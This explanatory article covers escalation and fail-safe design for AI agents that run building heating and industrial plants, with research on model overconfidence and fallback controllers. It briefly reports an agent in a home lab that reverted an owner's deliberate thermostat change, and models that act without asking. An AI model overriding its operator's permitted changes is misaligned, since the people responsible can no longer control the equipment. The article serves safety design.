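| The validator keeps rejecting proposals | The gateway has refused 75 °C twice for the same reason | Code counts the rejections |
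| No permitted action seems likely to help | The rooms keep cooling in every simulated plan | Code compares the forecasts, if the digital twin is good enough |
| The state is unfamiliar | The water is hot and the pump is running, but the rooms are cooling | Code detects unusual readings; explaining them depends largely on the model |
| The request is ambiguous | "Make the meeting room nicer for the visitors" | Code spots a missing room or value; the rest depends on the model |

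The gateway should place the first four kinds of call itself, because a few lines of code will report a conflict that a model probably won't report if it has misread a thermometer.

Unfamiliar states are harder to test for, but statistics help. Vyas and Mercangöz recorded 3,040 samples of their simulated acetone plant in normal operation, each containing 34 measurements and the outputs of the eight control loops. They used principal component analysis, a standard method, to find which values usually rise and fall together. The software then scores each new sample on how extreme it is within the normal pattern and how far it departs from that pattern. If either score exceeds its limit in three consecutive samples, taken half a minute apart, the software confirms a fault. In one test, a pressure sensor began to read low. The second score revealed this within a minute, while the first reacted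 strongly only about half an hour later.

An unusual state may still have a familiar cause, such as a failed pump. In each of the 20 scenarios, a rule-based program, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini ranked the possible causes when the software first confirmed a fault. The rule-based program ranked a true cause first in 14 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18, and all three always had a true cause in their top three. This suggests that the agent should call a person when the leading explanations require different actions. If the top three causes all require starting the standby pump, the agent can start it and leave the diagnosis for later.

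The office would need a full year of normal data for this kind of monitoring, because with only summer data, every frosty morning would look like a fault.

### When no permitted action works

In OperAItor's four scenarios with lost condenser cooling, vapour arrives faster than it condenses, the pressure in the column rises, and the drum runs short of liquid. Vyas and Mercangöz wrote up a program that used an exact simulation of the plant to try the permitted actions one at a time. It started standby pumps, changed the feed, released gas, applied emergency cooling and moved the column's temperature targets. None of these was enough, so the program chose to escalate.

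That was the right answer, even though it didn't save production. An operator might know a combination of actions that works, or could at least shut the plant down in an orderly way. Without intervention, the plant stopped between 9.3 and 13.2 minutes after the first fault. In a separate test, the monitoring software confirmed a loss of cooling within 1.5 minutes, so an immediate call would leave the operator roughly 8 to 12 minutes to act. The slowest agents averaged more than six minutes per decision, so they could use up most of this time before calling anyone.

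The language models in the main runs could choose "no action" but had no command for calling an operator. A designer should add one and let the agent use it before it runs out of retries.

The framework by Misra and colleagues likewise accepts "escalate", along with "verify" and "hold", when the plant's rules require it. In the office, verifying could mean comparing a thermometer with its neighbour, holding would mean leaving the boiler at 68 °C, and escalating would mean ringing the engineer. The framework evaluates the diagnosis and the action separately, so an agent that can't name the fault can still pass if it holds and calls for help, but it fails if it breaks a procedure, even after naming the fault correctly.

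A buyer should score agents in the same way. A test that gives credit only for solved faults rewards a lucky guess over a justified call for help. The test also needs the condition about the plant's rules, because otherwise an agent could pass by calling about everything. Holding can also be wrong, as with the leaking drum.

### How reliable the model's confidence is

Asking a model how sure it is may be an unreliable way to decide when the agent must call a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks. After one copy of a model had written a solution, another copy estimated the chance that the solution was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for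 Claude Opus 4.5.

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Designers can improve it fairly easily by fitting a correction to past results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, such a correction reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 0.42 to 0.01.

The correction does not help the model tell good solutions from bad ones. A common measure of that ability is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss scores 0.5, and GPT-5.2 Codex scored 0.58. After the correction, a model with a score this low will tend to give nearly every task a probability close to 35%, which is accurate on average but hardly helps to decide which tasks need a person.

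Changing the question helped somewhat. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing copy to look for bugs, it rated 45% of failed solutions at least 70% likely to work, down from 72%. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, but the difference is trivial compared with the cost of a burst pipe. The office could likewise ask what might go wrong if the boiler water rises to 68 °C.

The timing of an agent's confidence estimate also matters. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that stated their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. At the final step, their confidence separated successes from failures with a score of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged more than 0.60. The agents often changed their line of search, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they later dropped. A building agent should therefore probably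 state its confidence after it completes its plan but before it sends any command.

Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for matching its confidence to the outcome of tasks in simulated text environments. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not drop. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In the office, such an agent might learn that it finds questions about energy costs hard, but not notice that a particular answer is wrong.

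An agent's stated confidence also seems to add little. In experiments with four models, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Low confidence is a reasonable extra trigger for a call, but a call that the code requires should go ahead even when the agent is confident.

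### When a question is worth its cost

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds its cost:

$$p \times L \times c > C$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the agent's action is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it is, $c$ is the share of errors the person would catch, and $C$ is the combined loss from the interruption and the delay.

Suppose a wrong boiler command would cost $5,000 in burst pipes and the engineer would catch 80% of such errors. The interruption costs $15 and the delay $20. The agent should ask when

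$$p > \frac{35}{5{,}000 \times 0.8} = 0.00875,$$

or about 0.9%. An agent that is 99% sure should still ask.

At three in the morning, a half-asleep engineer might catch only 20% of the errors, and waking them might bring the total cost to $150. The threshold for calling then rises to 15%. A 10% chance of burst pipes falls below that threshold but is still unacceptable. Asking the engineer is a poor safeguard at that hour, so the agent needs tighter limits at night.

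The rule fails when $p$ is poorly estimated. If the true error probability is 2%, asking prevents an expected loss of $80 for a cost of $35. If the model estimates 0.5%, the expected saving appears to be only $20, so the agent goes ahead without asking. Each such decision costs the building $45 on average. If the model always estimates 5%, the agent asks every time, even when the risk is too low to justify the cost.

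Thresholds this low also require more precision than the models can provide. The models in the programming study rated their confidence from 0 to 100. If they answer in whole numbers, even 99 implies a 1% chance of error, so the agent should ask unless the model answers 100. Gemini 3 Pro gave answers close to 100 for nearly all of its solutions, but only about 20% of them worked. An agent like this would often not ask, and with an error rate of 80%, the avoidable loss would be $3,200 per action. Hathidara reduced calibration error to nearly 0.12, but even that is more than 13 times the threshold.

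The rule is most useful where the decision to ask barely depends on $p$. If a wrong thermostat setting costs $20 in discomfort, the threshold is above 100%, so the agent should never ask. For the boiler, the engineer can review past proposals and use the measured error rate for that type of action as $p$. Until the engineer has reviewed enough cases, the agent should ask about every action outside its standing limits.

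### Bounding how often an agent fails to ask

Robotics researchers have a way to set a threshold from data without trusting the model's probabilities. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues published in 2023, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Adapted to the office, it would work like this:

1. Collect 99 past situations in which an engineer has marked the right action.
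2. For each one, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right action from 1. The result is an error score.
3. Choose an error budget, such as 10%. Sort the scores from low to high and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. In a new situation, keep every action to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.
5. If exactly one action remains, carry it out. Otherwise, call the engineer.

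The set of actions will contain the right one at least 90% of the time, so the chance that the agent takes a wrong action without asking a person is at most 10%. If the model's scores are unreliable, the sets will be larger and the agent will ask more often, but the bound still holds.

The guarantee is an average over situations like the 99 in the collection. A guarantee based on summer cases doesn't carry over to a hard frost, and the errors may cluster in the most dangerous cases. The guarantee also requires the right action to be among the options, and in the condenser failures the single actions didn't include it. A 10% budget is far looser than the 0.9% threshold for the boiler. Matching that threshold requires at least 111 marked cases. With exactly 111, the worst case in the collection sets the cut-off, so the agent would probably ask about almost everything.

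Later methods extend the idea. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, takes the worst error from any step of each calibration mission, so that its bound covers the whole mission. This matters because a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of being right if each step independently has a 95% chance. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that processes images and text. The robot generates several possible actions, predicts their outcomes and describes them in words. The model then assesses which actions suit the task, within an error budget that the user sets. A building agent could use its digital twin's forecasts in a similar way.

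### Unclear requests in the home

Code handles ambiguous requests less well than any other trigger. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests 13 models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes, 150 of which contain vague or incomplete requests. Under its instructions, which resemble the last step of the method above, the agent should act if there is only one reasonable interpretation and otherwise ask one short question. For example, if somebody says the living room is a little hot and the room has both a fan and an air conditioner, the agent should ask which one to adjust.

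In one setup, the models received a full description of the home and had to answer at once. In the other, they started with a list of rooms and devices and used tools to look up the rest. The first two columns below show success on the ambiguous requests. The last two show the number of errors across all the tasks in the first setup.

| Model | Answering at once | Using tools | Asked needlessly | Acted when it should have asked |
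|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 92% | 33 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 91% | 14 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 85% | 60 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65% | 85% | 85 | 26 |

Tools improved the results on ambiguous requests for 12 of the 13 models. The setups with and without tools also required different answer formats, which may explain part of the gain. Still, checking the home first takes little effort and can make it unnecessary to ask the person.

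Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often acted when it should have asked, while GPT-5.4 more often asked needlessly. These error counts matter for choosing a model because needless questions would be irritating with lamps but are the safer error with door locks.

Asking a good question doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one task, the user explained that a reception room should feel warm and welcoming to guests, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The agent spent most of its ten permitted tool calls inspecting the lamps. It adjusted one lamp and ran out of calls before it reached the air conditioning or the music.

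The HomeBench benchmark (2025) mixes valid device commands with invalid ones, which the agent should refuse. The SimuHome benchmark (2026) adds a simulation in which time passes and tests whether agents recognise when they need to ask. A refusal should give a reason, such as "there is no air conditioner in this room", so that the person can correct the request.

Agents are also poor at learning when to stop asking. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), agents worked with four simulated users over 99 sessions each. Agents that searched past conversations learned how each user wanted to be helped no better than agents without memory. Agents that kept notes in files were more accurate, but they applied preferences in the wrong contexts. If the engineer doesn't want calls about ventilation at weekends, that rule belongs in the gateway's settings.

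### What the call should contain

When the timetable error switches the office boiler off on a Friday night, the agent's message might read:

> The boiler has been off since 23:00 because of a timetable entry. At 23:20, it was 17.5 °C on the north side and −10 °C outside. The pipes are at risk from about 16:00 on Saturday, so heating must start by 13:50. You can switch the boiler on, leave it off, or ring back. If nobody answers, the boiler stays off and frost protection remains active.

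The message gives the problem, the evidence and its age, the decision needed, the deadline and the default. It should also include anything the agent has already tried. The action record designed by Misra and colleagues supplies most of the other useful fields, including the checks already made and whether the action is reversible.

When the cause is uncertain, the message should include evidence against the leading explanation and a check that would settle the matter. OperAItor's diagnosis module asks the language model for both. The message should omit raw confidence figures, because Misra and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong recommendation can encourage people to over-rely on the system, and the programming study shows how inflated such figures can be.

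The agent must call someone who can act on the problem. A question about an ambiguous request should go to the person who made the request, and a question about the boiler should go to the engineer. If the agent sends a question to everyone at once, each person may assume that someone else has replied.

If the first person doesn't answer, the gateway should try the next one. All the waiting periods together have to fit within the time budget. For the boiler, the sequence could be:

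| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 23:22 | Silent message to the engineer |
| 7:00 | Phone call to the engineer |
| 7:15 | Phone call to a deputy |
| 7:30 | Phone call to the building manager |
| 8:00 | Phone call to the heating contractor's emergency line |

The last call leaves almost six hours before the heating has to start. Letting the engineer sleep is reasonable because the cooling calculation predicts nearly 9 °C at seven. If any room drops below 8 °C before then, the prediction was too high and the gateway should ring the engineer at once. If a reflux pump fails, there is time for only one alert to a staffed control room.

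Acknowledging a call is different from dealing with it. In OperAItor, acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the plant. In the office, tapping "seen" should stop the ringing and start a second timer for the decision. If that timer runs out, the gateway should ring the next person, because the engineer may have tapped the screen and gone back to sleep.

The designer also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The agent must never have more authority after an unanswered call than it had before.

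| Reason for the call | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Action outside authority | The action does not happen |
| Missing or conflicting readings | The affected room returns to the timetable |
| Repeated rejections | The last accepted setting stays in place |
| No permitted action helps | The agent makes no more changes; the boiler's own controls and frost protection continue |
| Unfamiliar state | The agent can only advise; the timetable takes over |
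| Ambiguous request | Nothing changes, and the request expires that evening |

### How many calls a person can handle

Control rooms have long had limits on the number of alarms. Under ISA-18.2, the alarm-management standard of the International Society of Automation, about 150 alarms a day per operator (roughly one every ten minutes) is probably acceptable, and about 300 (roughly two every ten minutes) is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

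One of the best-known alarm floods preceded the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The UK Health and Safety Executive found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. A valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators acknowledging alarms at that rate have little chance of working out that the display is wrong.

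An agent's calls count towards the same limit. If an operator already handles 140 alarms a day, an agent that adds 20 calls brings the total above 150. An engineer on call from home can handle far fewer. The office might allow two calls a night. If a third is needed, the gateway should still place it but also suspend the agent until morning, because something is wrong with either the building or the agent.

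Two simple measures reduce the number of calls. The gateway can group symptoms with the same cause, so that a failed pump that leaves 12 rooms cold produces one call. It can also use separate thresholds for starting and clearing an alarm, as OperAItor does. If a cold-room alarm starts at 16 °C and clears only at 17 °C, a room that hovers around 16 °C won't trigger a new call every ten minutes.

### Sorting alarms at Nvidia's Voyager building

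Language models can also filter alarms before they reach a person. Honeywell tested this at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters building of roughly 750,000 square feet, and the published results come from Honeywell itself. Honeywell's chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, told Lichtenberg that 90% to 95% of the alarms in the security and access-control system were false. Eight or nine people per shift were clearing them. Honeywell trained Nvidia's open Nemotron model on its own engineering knowledge to separate real alarms from noise, and reports that this cut unnecessary alerts by up to 90%.

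The false-alarm rate is for security and access control, while the reduction is for alerts related to the building management system, so the two percentages can't be combined to work out how many security alarms the guards no longer see.

The savings from filtering out false alarms also have to be weighed against the real alarms that the filter hides. Suppose a building has 1,000 alarms, of which 950 are false and 50 are real, and a filter removes 90% of the false ones, or 855. If clearing each false alarm costs $2 of staff time, the filter saves $1,710. Now suppose it also hides one real alarm. Using the earlier figures, the problem causes a $5,000 loss and a person would have caught it 80% of the time, so hiding the alarm costs $4,000 on average. The filter therefore loses money even though it let through 98% of the real alarms.

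The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because guards who clear false alarms all day also miss real ones. If the filter lets them catch 90% of the remaining real alarms instead of 80%, that more than makes up for the real alarms it removes. The building's owner needs to measure both error rates, but the average loss shouldn't be the only criterion. Alarms for fire, gas and the boiler cut-out should bypass the filter, because missing even one could kill someone.

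At Voyager, operators can open each alarm the model has classified and mark whether they agree. This is useful, but they need to check suppressed alarms as well as those that get through. In the example, one of the 856 suppressed alarms is real, so a random check of 50 would find it only about 6% of the time. Staff could learn more by propping a secure door open at an agreed time each week and seeing whether the alarm reaches the guard.

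## Keeping equipment safe when the agent, a sensor or the network fails

The agent can call the engineer only if the agent, the sensors and the network are all working, and eventually one of them will fail. *Fault tolerance* can mean that the agent helps the plant survive a fault, such as a broken pump, or that the plant survives a fault in the agent. An agent that handles broken pumps well can still crash and leave the boiler at the wrong temperature.

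### When the agent handles a fault in the plant

*Fault-tolerant control* keeps a plant running acceptably after something breaks. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues use language models for only two steps of the cycle of planning, simulating and checking outlined earlier. One agent uses a map of permitted operating states to choose which state to aim for. A second agent chooses which pumps and valves to switch on, or the new setpoints. Ordinary code monitors the plant, runs the simulations and checks the results. The models look up the equipment, its limits and its known faults in a database that links all three.

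The researchers tried this on two simulated plants. One had four connected tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. The other was a stirred chemical reactor whose feedback loops control inflow, level and temperature. They ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models.

| Plant | Fault | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Pump failure | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
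| Tanks | Clogging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tanks | Sensor fault | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Tanks | Leak | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor | Weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor | Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The published totals for the tanks, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, match these rows if the totals include ten runs without a fault.

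When controlling the tanks, GPT-4o mini never left out a pump or valve that the plan needed. With the weakened pump, it mistakenly switched on the main pump as well, although the chosen operating state didn't call for it. A designer can prevent this by giving the second agent only the equipment that the chosen state allows.

The fouled reactor is an example of a good recovery. Deposits reduce the cooling, so the temperature keeps rising even after the cooling valve has opened fully. The agent then reduces the inflow. The reaction produces less heat and the reactor stabilizes, though it also makes less product.

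In the stuck-valve test, GPT-4.1 mini typically needed about two corrections before its plan passed. GPT-4o mini mostly used up its five retries, and a fixed fallback policy took over. Vyas and colleagues count the fallback runs as failures because they were testing the model. The reactor may well have stayed in operation during those runs, so a plant owner would want a separate score for the fallback.

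Each decision took two or three seconds and whole runs averaged 33 to 52 seconds, which is fast enough for slow processes. The more serious limitation is that the monitoring code identified the fault for the models, and the simulation can only test a plan against faults that somebody has already modelled.

### Failure cases in Home Assistant

Household failures are usually smaller, but there is often no engineer to deal with them. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, who gave their agent Home Assistant's general programming interface, also built a test of 50 failure cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the cases, and the researchers checked each by hand. The ten categories are power failures, integration outages, half-finished automations, cascading failures, preparation for events such as storms, threats to life, cloud outages, disagreeing sensors, split networks and updates that need undoing.

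They scored six models on 25 of the cases using F1, which compares the model's commands with a stored answer and penalises missing and unnecessary commands. A perfect score is 100. They tested each model in four setups: alone, with automatically tuned instructions, as a ReAct agent and as a Reflexion agent. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning, acting and observing the result, and a Reflexion agent also writes itself notes about what went wrong. The table gives each model's best score across the four setups, next to its best score on ordinary requests involving several devices.

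| Model | Ordinary requests | Failure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 89.9 | 48.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.6 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.4 | 41.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7 | 41.2 |

The lowest score in any setup on the failure cases was 33.2. Averaged over the six models, the scores were 43.4 for the unmodified models, 43.5 for ReAct and 42.3 for Reflexion, and each individual score has a margin of error of 5 to 10 points. These results barely support Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that agents do better than single replies on failures, or their recommendation to use agents for that job.

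The gap in scores between ordinary requests and failures is much larger, at least for the four stronger models. The scoring method may explain some of it, because a household can often respond sensibly to a power cut in several ways, but the stored answer contains only one. Newer models may also do better.

Improving the model wouldn't help in some of these cases, though. An agent that runs in the cloud can't respond to an internet outage, because the outage cuts it off from the home. Running the model at home removes that dependence but adds another computer that can fail.

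### Ways an agent can fail

The table lists eight failures that the office has to survive even if the model is excellent.

| Failure | How it shows | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model service down | No reply, or an error | Watchdog timer; return to the timetable |
| Slow reply | The answer relies on old readings | A deadline, after which the gateway discards the answer |
| Malformed command | The gateway rejects it | The last accepted setting stays until it expires |
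| Lost memory | The agent repeats work or ignores an earlier instruction | A record kept outside the model |
| Repeated action | The same command appears twice in the log | Commands that are safe to repeat |
| Biased sensor | A steady, plausible reading that disagrees with other evidence | Redundant sensing |
| Stuck actuator | The control system accepts the command but nothing warms up | Reading back the physical result |
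| Two agents writing to one device | The setting flips back and forth | A single writer, and a manual override that outranks it |

An *actuator* is the part that physically carries out a command, such as a valve or a relay.

### Watchdogs and expiring setpoints

A *watchdog timer* counts down to zero unless a program keeps resetting it. If the program stops, the timer runs out and triggers a fixed action. The office agent could reset a 25-minute timer at the end of each ten-minute cycle. One missed cycle would have no effect, but after two in a row the timer would return the building to its timetable.

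The agent should reset the timer only after completing a full cycle with fresh readings. If a separate part of the program sends the reset, that part may keep sending it while the model is stuck. The timer also has to run on different hardware from the agent, or one power cut will stop both.

TC Lab Blog's *The Agent Goes Autonomous* describes a failure that a watchdog would catch. In a small home laboratory for growing mint, Claude ran every 15 minutes on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. When the computer restarted after losing power, the program that served the sensor readings started automatically, but the agent didn't. Anyone looking at the live readings could easily have assumed that the agent was running too. The owner then registered the agent as a system service so that it would start automatically too.

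A watchdog detects only silence. If the agent replies punctually with bad values, it resets the timer every time.

An *expiring setpoint* is valid only for a set time. For example, the agent sends "55 °C for the next 30 minutes" and renews the command every cycle. If the renewals stop for any reason, the controller drops the value and returns to the timetable, without anyone having to work out what failed. The lifetime should cover a few cycles so that one slow reply doesn't make the boiler switch back and forth, but it must be much shorter than the time budget.

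Much building equipment doesn't do this by default. BACnet, a widely used communication standard for buildings, gives a controllable setting 16 priority slots, and the controller uses the value in the lowest-numbered occupied slot. An engineer's manual command normally goes in slot 8. The agent could use slot 10 and the timetable slot 16, so that the engineer overrides the agent, which overrides the timetable. But a value normally stays in its slot until something clears it. If the agent fails, its last command keeps overriding the timetable unless the designer has added an expiry.

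### A night without a network

Suppose it is a weeknight in January and −10 °C outside. An office boiler's timetable keeps its water at 65 °C overnight and raises it to 75 °C at 4:00, to bring the rooms from 17 to 20 °C by 8:00. At 1:50 the agent finds the rooms on target and lowers the water to 55 °C to save gas. At 2:00 the network link to the boiler fails.

A rough calculation shows what this does to the rooms. Suppose that, for each degree of temperature difference, the radiators deliver 0.8 times as much heat as the building loses. With water at $W$ degrees and the radiators fully open, the rooms move towards

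$$T_{\text{final}} = \frac{0.8\,W - 10}{1.8},$$

which is 18.9 °C for water at 55 °C and 27.8 °C for water at 75 °C, although the thermostats would stop the heating at 20. The unheated building's time constant of 20 hours shrinks to 20/1.8, or about 11.1 hours, so $t$ hours after the warm-up begins the rooms are at

$$T(t) = T_{\text{final}} - (T_{\text{final}} - 17)\,e^{-t/11.1}.$$

| Time | If the setpoint stays | If it expires after 30 minutes |
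|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | The agent lowers the water to 55 °C | The agent lowers the water to 55 °C |
| 2:00 | The link fails; the boiler holds 55 °C | The link fails; the boiler holds 55 °C |
| 2:20 | Nothing changes | The boiler returns to 65 °C |
| 4:00 | The timetable calls for 75 °C, but the agent's command outranks it | The boiler goes to 75 °C |
| 8:00 | The rooms are at 17.6 °C | The rooms are at 20 °C |
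| 8:15 | The engineer clears the old command at the boiler | The engineer looks into the network fault |
| 11:15 | The rooms reach 20 °C | |

In the case shown in the middle column, no ordinary boiler alarm would sound, because the feedback loop keeps the water at its 55 °C target all night. The authority table bars the agent from setting the water below 55 °C, so the staff get cold but nothing worse happens. If the agent had been able to switch the boiler off, the same broken cable could have led to burst pipes.

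The expiry timer must run on the boiler's side of the link. If it runs in a gateway at the other end and the link is down, the gateway cannot signal the boiler when the command expires at 2:20. If an old boiler controller does not support timers, a small device in the boiler room, wired directly to the controller, can run the timer instead.

The gateway should also message the engineer over a mobile connection, since the office network may be down. A delay in answering until morning matters little, because the heating is back on its timetable. When the link returns, the gateway should discard any commands that queued up during the outage, and the agent should check the building's current state before sending a new one.

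Returning to the timetable is safe only if the timetable is correct. In the earlier example, where a mistaken entry switched the boiler off on a Friday night, an expiring setpoint would have returned the boiler to that entry. The security agencies' advice to keep conventional automation as a fallback therefore requires some maintenance, because somebody has to keep the timetable correct even though the building rarely uses it.

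### The tomato plant that Claude tended

In the best-known attempt to leave an agent in charge of physical equipment for months, Claude grew a tomato plant called Sol. Martin DeVido, a developer in Boise, Idaho, connected Claude to sensors, a camera, a grow light, a heat mat, a fan and a water pump. dri.es' *Claude is growing a tomato plant* reports that Claude ran about every 30 minutes, read the temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and soil moisture, and decided what to switch on. HortiDaily's *Experiment tests using AI to grow tomatoes without human involvement* gives the interval as 15 to 30 minutes. The plant survived for 100 days and bore fruit.

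The summary of DeVido's talk in Anthropic's *Claude and Sol the trophy tomato* (2026) mentions a crash on day 30 and a "guardian daemon for fail-safe recovery", a background program that ran alongside the agent. The daemon was a safety net of a kind, although DeVido, writing as @d33v33d0 in *CLAUDE + SOL*, describes the project as having no human backup and no safety net.

Accounts of the crash differ. *Sol, the tomato grown by an AI*, a tribute page, says it happened on day 34 because of a programming error in the microcontroller, the small computer that operated the devices. By that account, the plant spent 14 hours in the dark and was wilting when Claude came back and switched everything on. HortiDaily also says the AI restored the equipment and doesn't mention the guardian program. Anyone copying the design would need to know what Claude and the guardian program each did, because a model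 can't restart anything while it is offline.

If the 14-hour figure is right, the plant's own robustness explains much of it. The simulated acetone plant's protective system stops production 6.9 minutes after the reflux pump fails.

DeVido's other problem was memory. Each reading and decision adds to the text the model has to process, and a simple design would exceed the model's limit within days. The system therefore summarized its history as it ran. But a summary can leave things out, and if the office agent's summary omitted the note that contractors have the ducts open, the agent would have no reason to leave the heating alone. Instructions like that belong in the gateway, where summarizing can't remove them.

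One plant is enough to prove that an agent can do this on real hardware and with real crashes, but it is very little evidence of how often it would work. One success can't rule out a survival rate as low as 1 in 20 at the usual 95% confidence level, because a single attempt would still succeed 5% of the time at that rate. The project also had no second plant on a cheap timer, which might have done just as well. DeVido has an interest in the story too, since a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that fans created around the tomato, is paying for the project's expansion, according to Semafor. Designers can probably learn more from the crash than from the fact that the plant bore fruit.

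### Repeated commands and competing writers

When a confirmation fails to arrive, the agent can't tell whether the command was lost or only the confirmation. The natural response is to resend the command, so commands have to be safe to repeat. Suppose a boiler's target temperature is 65 °C and the agent sends "lower it by 5 °C". The boiler lowers the target to 60 °C, but the confirmation is lost and the agent resends the command, which lowers the target to 55 °C. If the agent had sent "set it to 60 °C", the second copy would have changed nothing.

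A late copy of an old command can still undo a newer one, for example when "60 °C" arrives after "70 °C". Numbering the commands prevents this if the controller ignores any command whose number is not higher than that of the last one it accepted.

Some commands specify an amount to deliver instead of a target value to reach. One of Claude's watering decisions for the tomato was a 200 ml dose, and a pump that runs that order twice delivers 400 ml. An order number is essential here so that the pump can recognize a repeat. A daily maximum is also sensible, because an agent that has lost its memory might place a new order for water it has already given.

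The mint laboratory also had programs that issued conflicting commands, as TC Lab Blog's *Why Plants Grow in the Dark* describes. The owner wanted to switch the heater on briefly to see the temperature rise. A Claude session on a laptop switched it on, but the thermostat program, which ran every 30 seconds, switched it off again because the room was already warm. The owner then raised the thermostat's target to 30 °C. Within a minute, the monitoring agent classed the new target as dangerous and changed it back. The test worked only after the owner stopped the agent.

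Each program worked as its designer intended, and the agent reasonably treated 30 °C as suspect. The laboratory had no rule for whose command takes priority. In the office, only the gateway writes to the boiler, and it already gives manual changes priority. A physical switch at the boiler should override even the gateway, because the gateway can also fail.

Two Claude sessions in the same laboratory edited one file of dashboard code at the same time, and the later version silently erased a chart that the other session had added. Somebody notices a missing chart and restores it, but if agents overwrite a boiler setting this way, both may keep working for hours from a setting that is no longer in effect.

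### Wrong readings and equipment that does not move

Reading a command back can wrongly suggest that equipment is working. A housemate in the mint laboratory switched the radiator off at its own switch. The relay supplying it still showed "on", so the heating appeared to be working while the room cooled from 23 to 20 °C over ten hours. The relay could also measure power, and a heater that draws no power is not heating. The owner began recording the power every 30 seconds, which could reveal the same fault almost at once.

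The office agent already reads back the water and room temperatures, and a gas-flow reading would reveal a failed burner sooner. If the water temperature doesn't follow its target, the agent loses its authority over the boiler, as the authority table specifies. Otherwise the agent might keep raising the target for a stuck valve, and the rooms would overheat when the valve came free.

The gateway needs to compare each sensor with an independent measurement. With only one thermometer, a bias of 3 °C looks like a real change in temperature. With two, the gateway can detect that they disagree but can't tell which is wrong. With three, it can use the middle value. If the readings are 17, 17.5 and 21 °C, it uses 17.5, so the faulty sensor has little influence. This fails if all three share a cause of error, such as being mounted on a wall that gets the morning sun. A different kind of measurement,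 such as the temperature of the water returning from the radiators, is less likely to be wrong in the same way.

An agent can also receive the wrong data from accurate sensors. The laboratory's agent asked for the past hour of readings and received 497 instead of about 120. Two parts of the software wrote dates in slightly different formats, so the query returned everything since midnight. No error appeared, and the agent analysed the night's trend as if it were the last hour's. The owner spotted the bug from the count, but a line of code that checks the number and age of the readings would have caught it on the first day.

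### Simplex and what it needs

Each of these mechanisms catches particular failures. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex* architecture in the 1990s to do something broader: let people run a sophisticated, unverified controller without risking the equipment. It pairs that controller with a simple, trusted one. A decision module monitors the state of the plant and switches to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the plant safe.

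"Too late" has an exact meaning. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the trusted controller can keep the plant within its safety limits. If the module checks every $\Delta$ minutes, it may leave the agent in charge in state $x$ only if

$$\text{Reach}(x, \Delta) \subseteq R,$$

where $\text{Reach}(x, \Delta)$ contains every state that the plant could get into before the next check, whatever the agent does.

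In the office, the agent is the unverified controller and the timetable is the trusted one. Suppose the rooms must stay above 5 °C, the heating needs two hours to take effect and the module checks every ten minutes. In the worst case, the agent has somehow stopped the heating completely just after a check. The room then cools for two hours and ten minutes, or 2.17 hours, before the timetable can help. At −10 °C outside, the lowest safe temperature for leaving the agent in charge is

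$$-10 + 15\,e^{2.17/20} \approx 6.7\ °\text{C}.$$

At −20 °C outside, the same calculation gives 7.9 °C, so a fixed threshold of 7 °C would work on an ordinary winter night but fail on an exceptionally cold one.

Vyas and colleagues designed a similar fallback that takes over when the models have run out of time or retries. Simplex takes over based on the plant's state, so it also works when the agent responds on time and confidently but is wrong.

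Its guarantee depends on four conditions. Somebody must have shown, by proof or thorough testing, that the trusted controller can recover from every state in $R$. The module's readings must be correct, because a sensor that shows 12 °C in a room at 6 °C will leave the agent in control when the trusted controller should take over. The module and the trusted controller must keep running when the agent's computer, power supply or network fails. The equipment must also still respond, because neither controller can heat a room with a seized burner.

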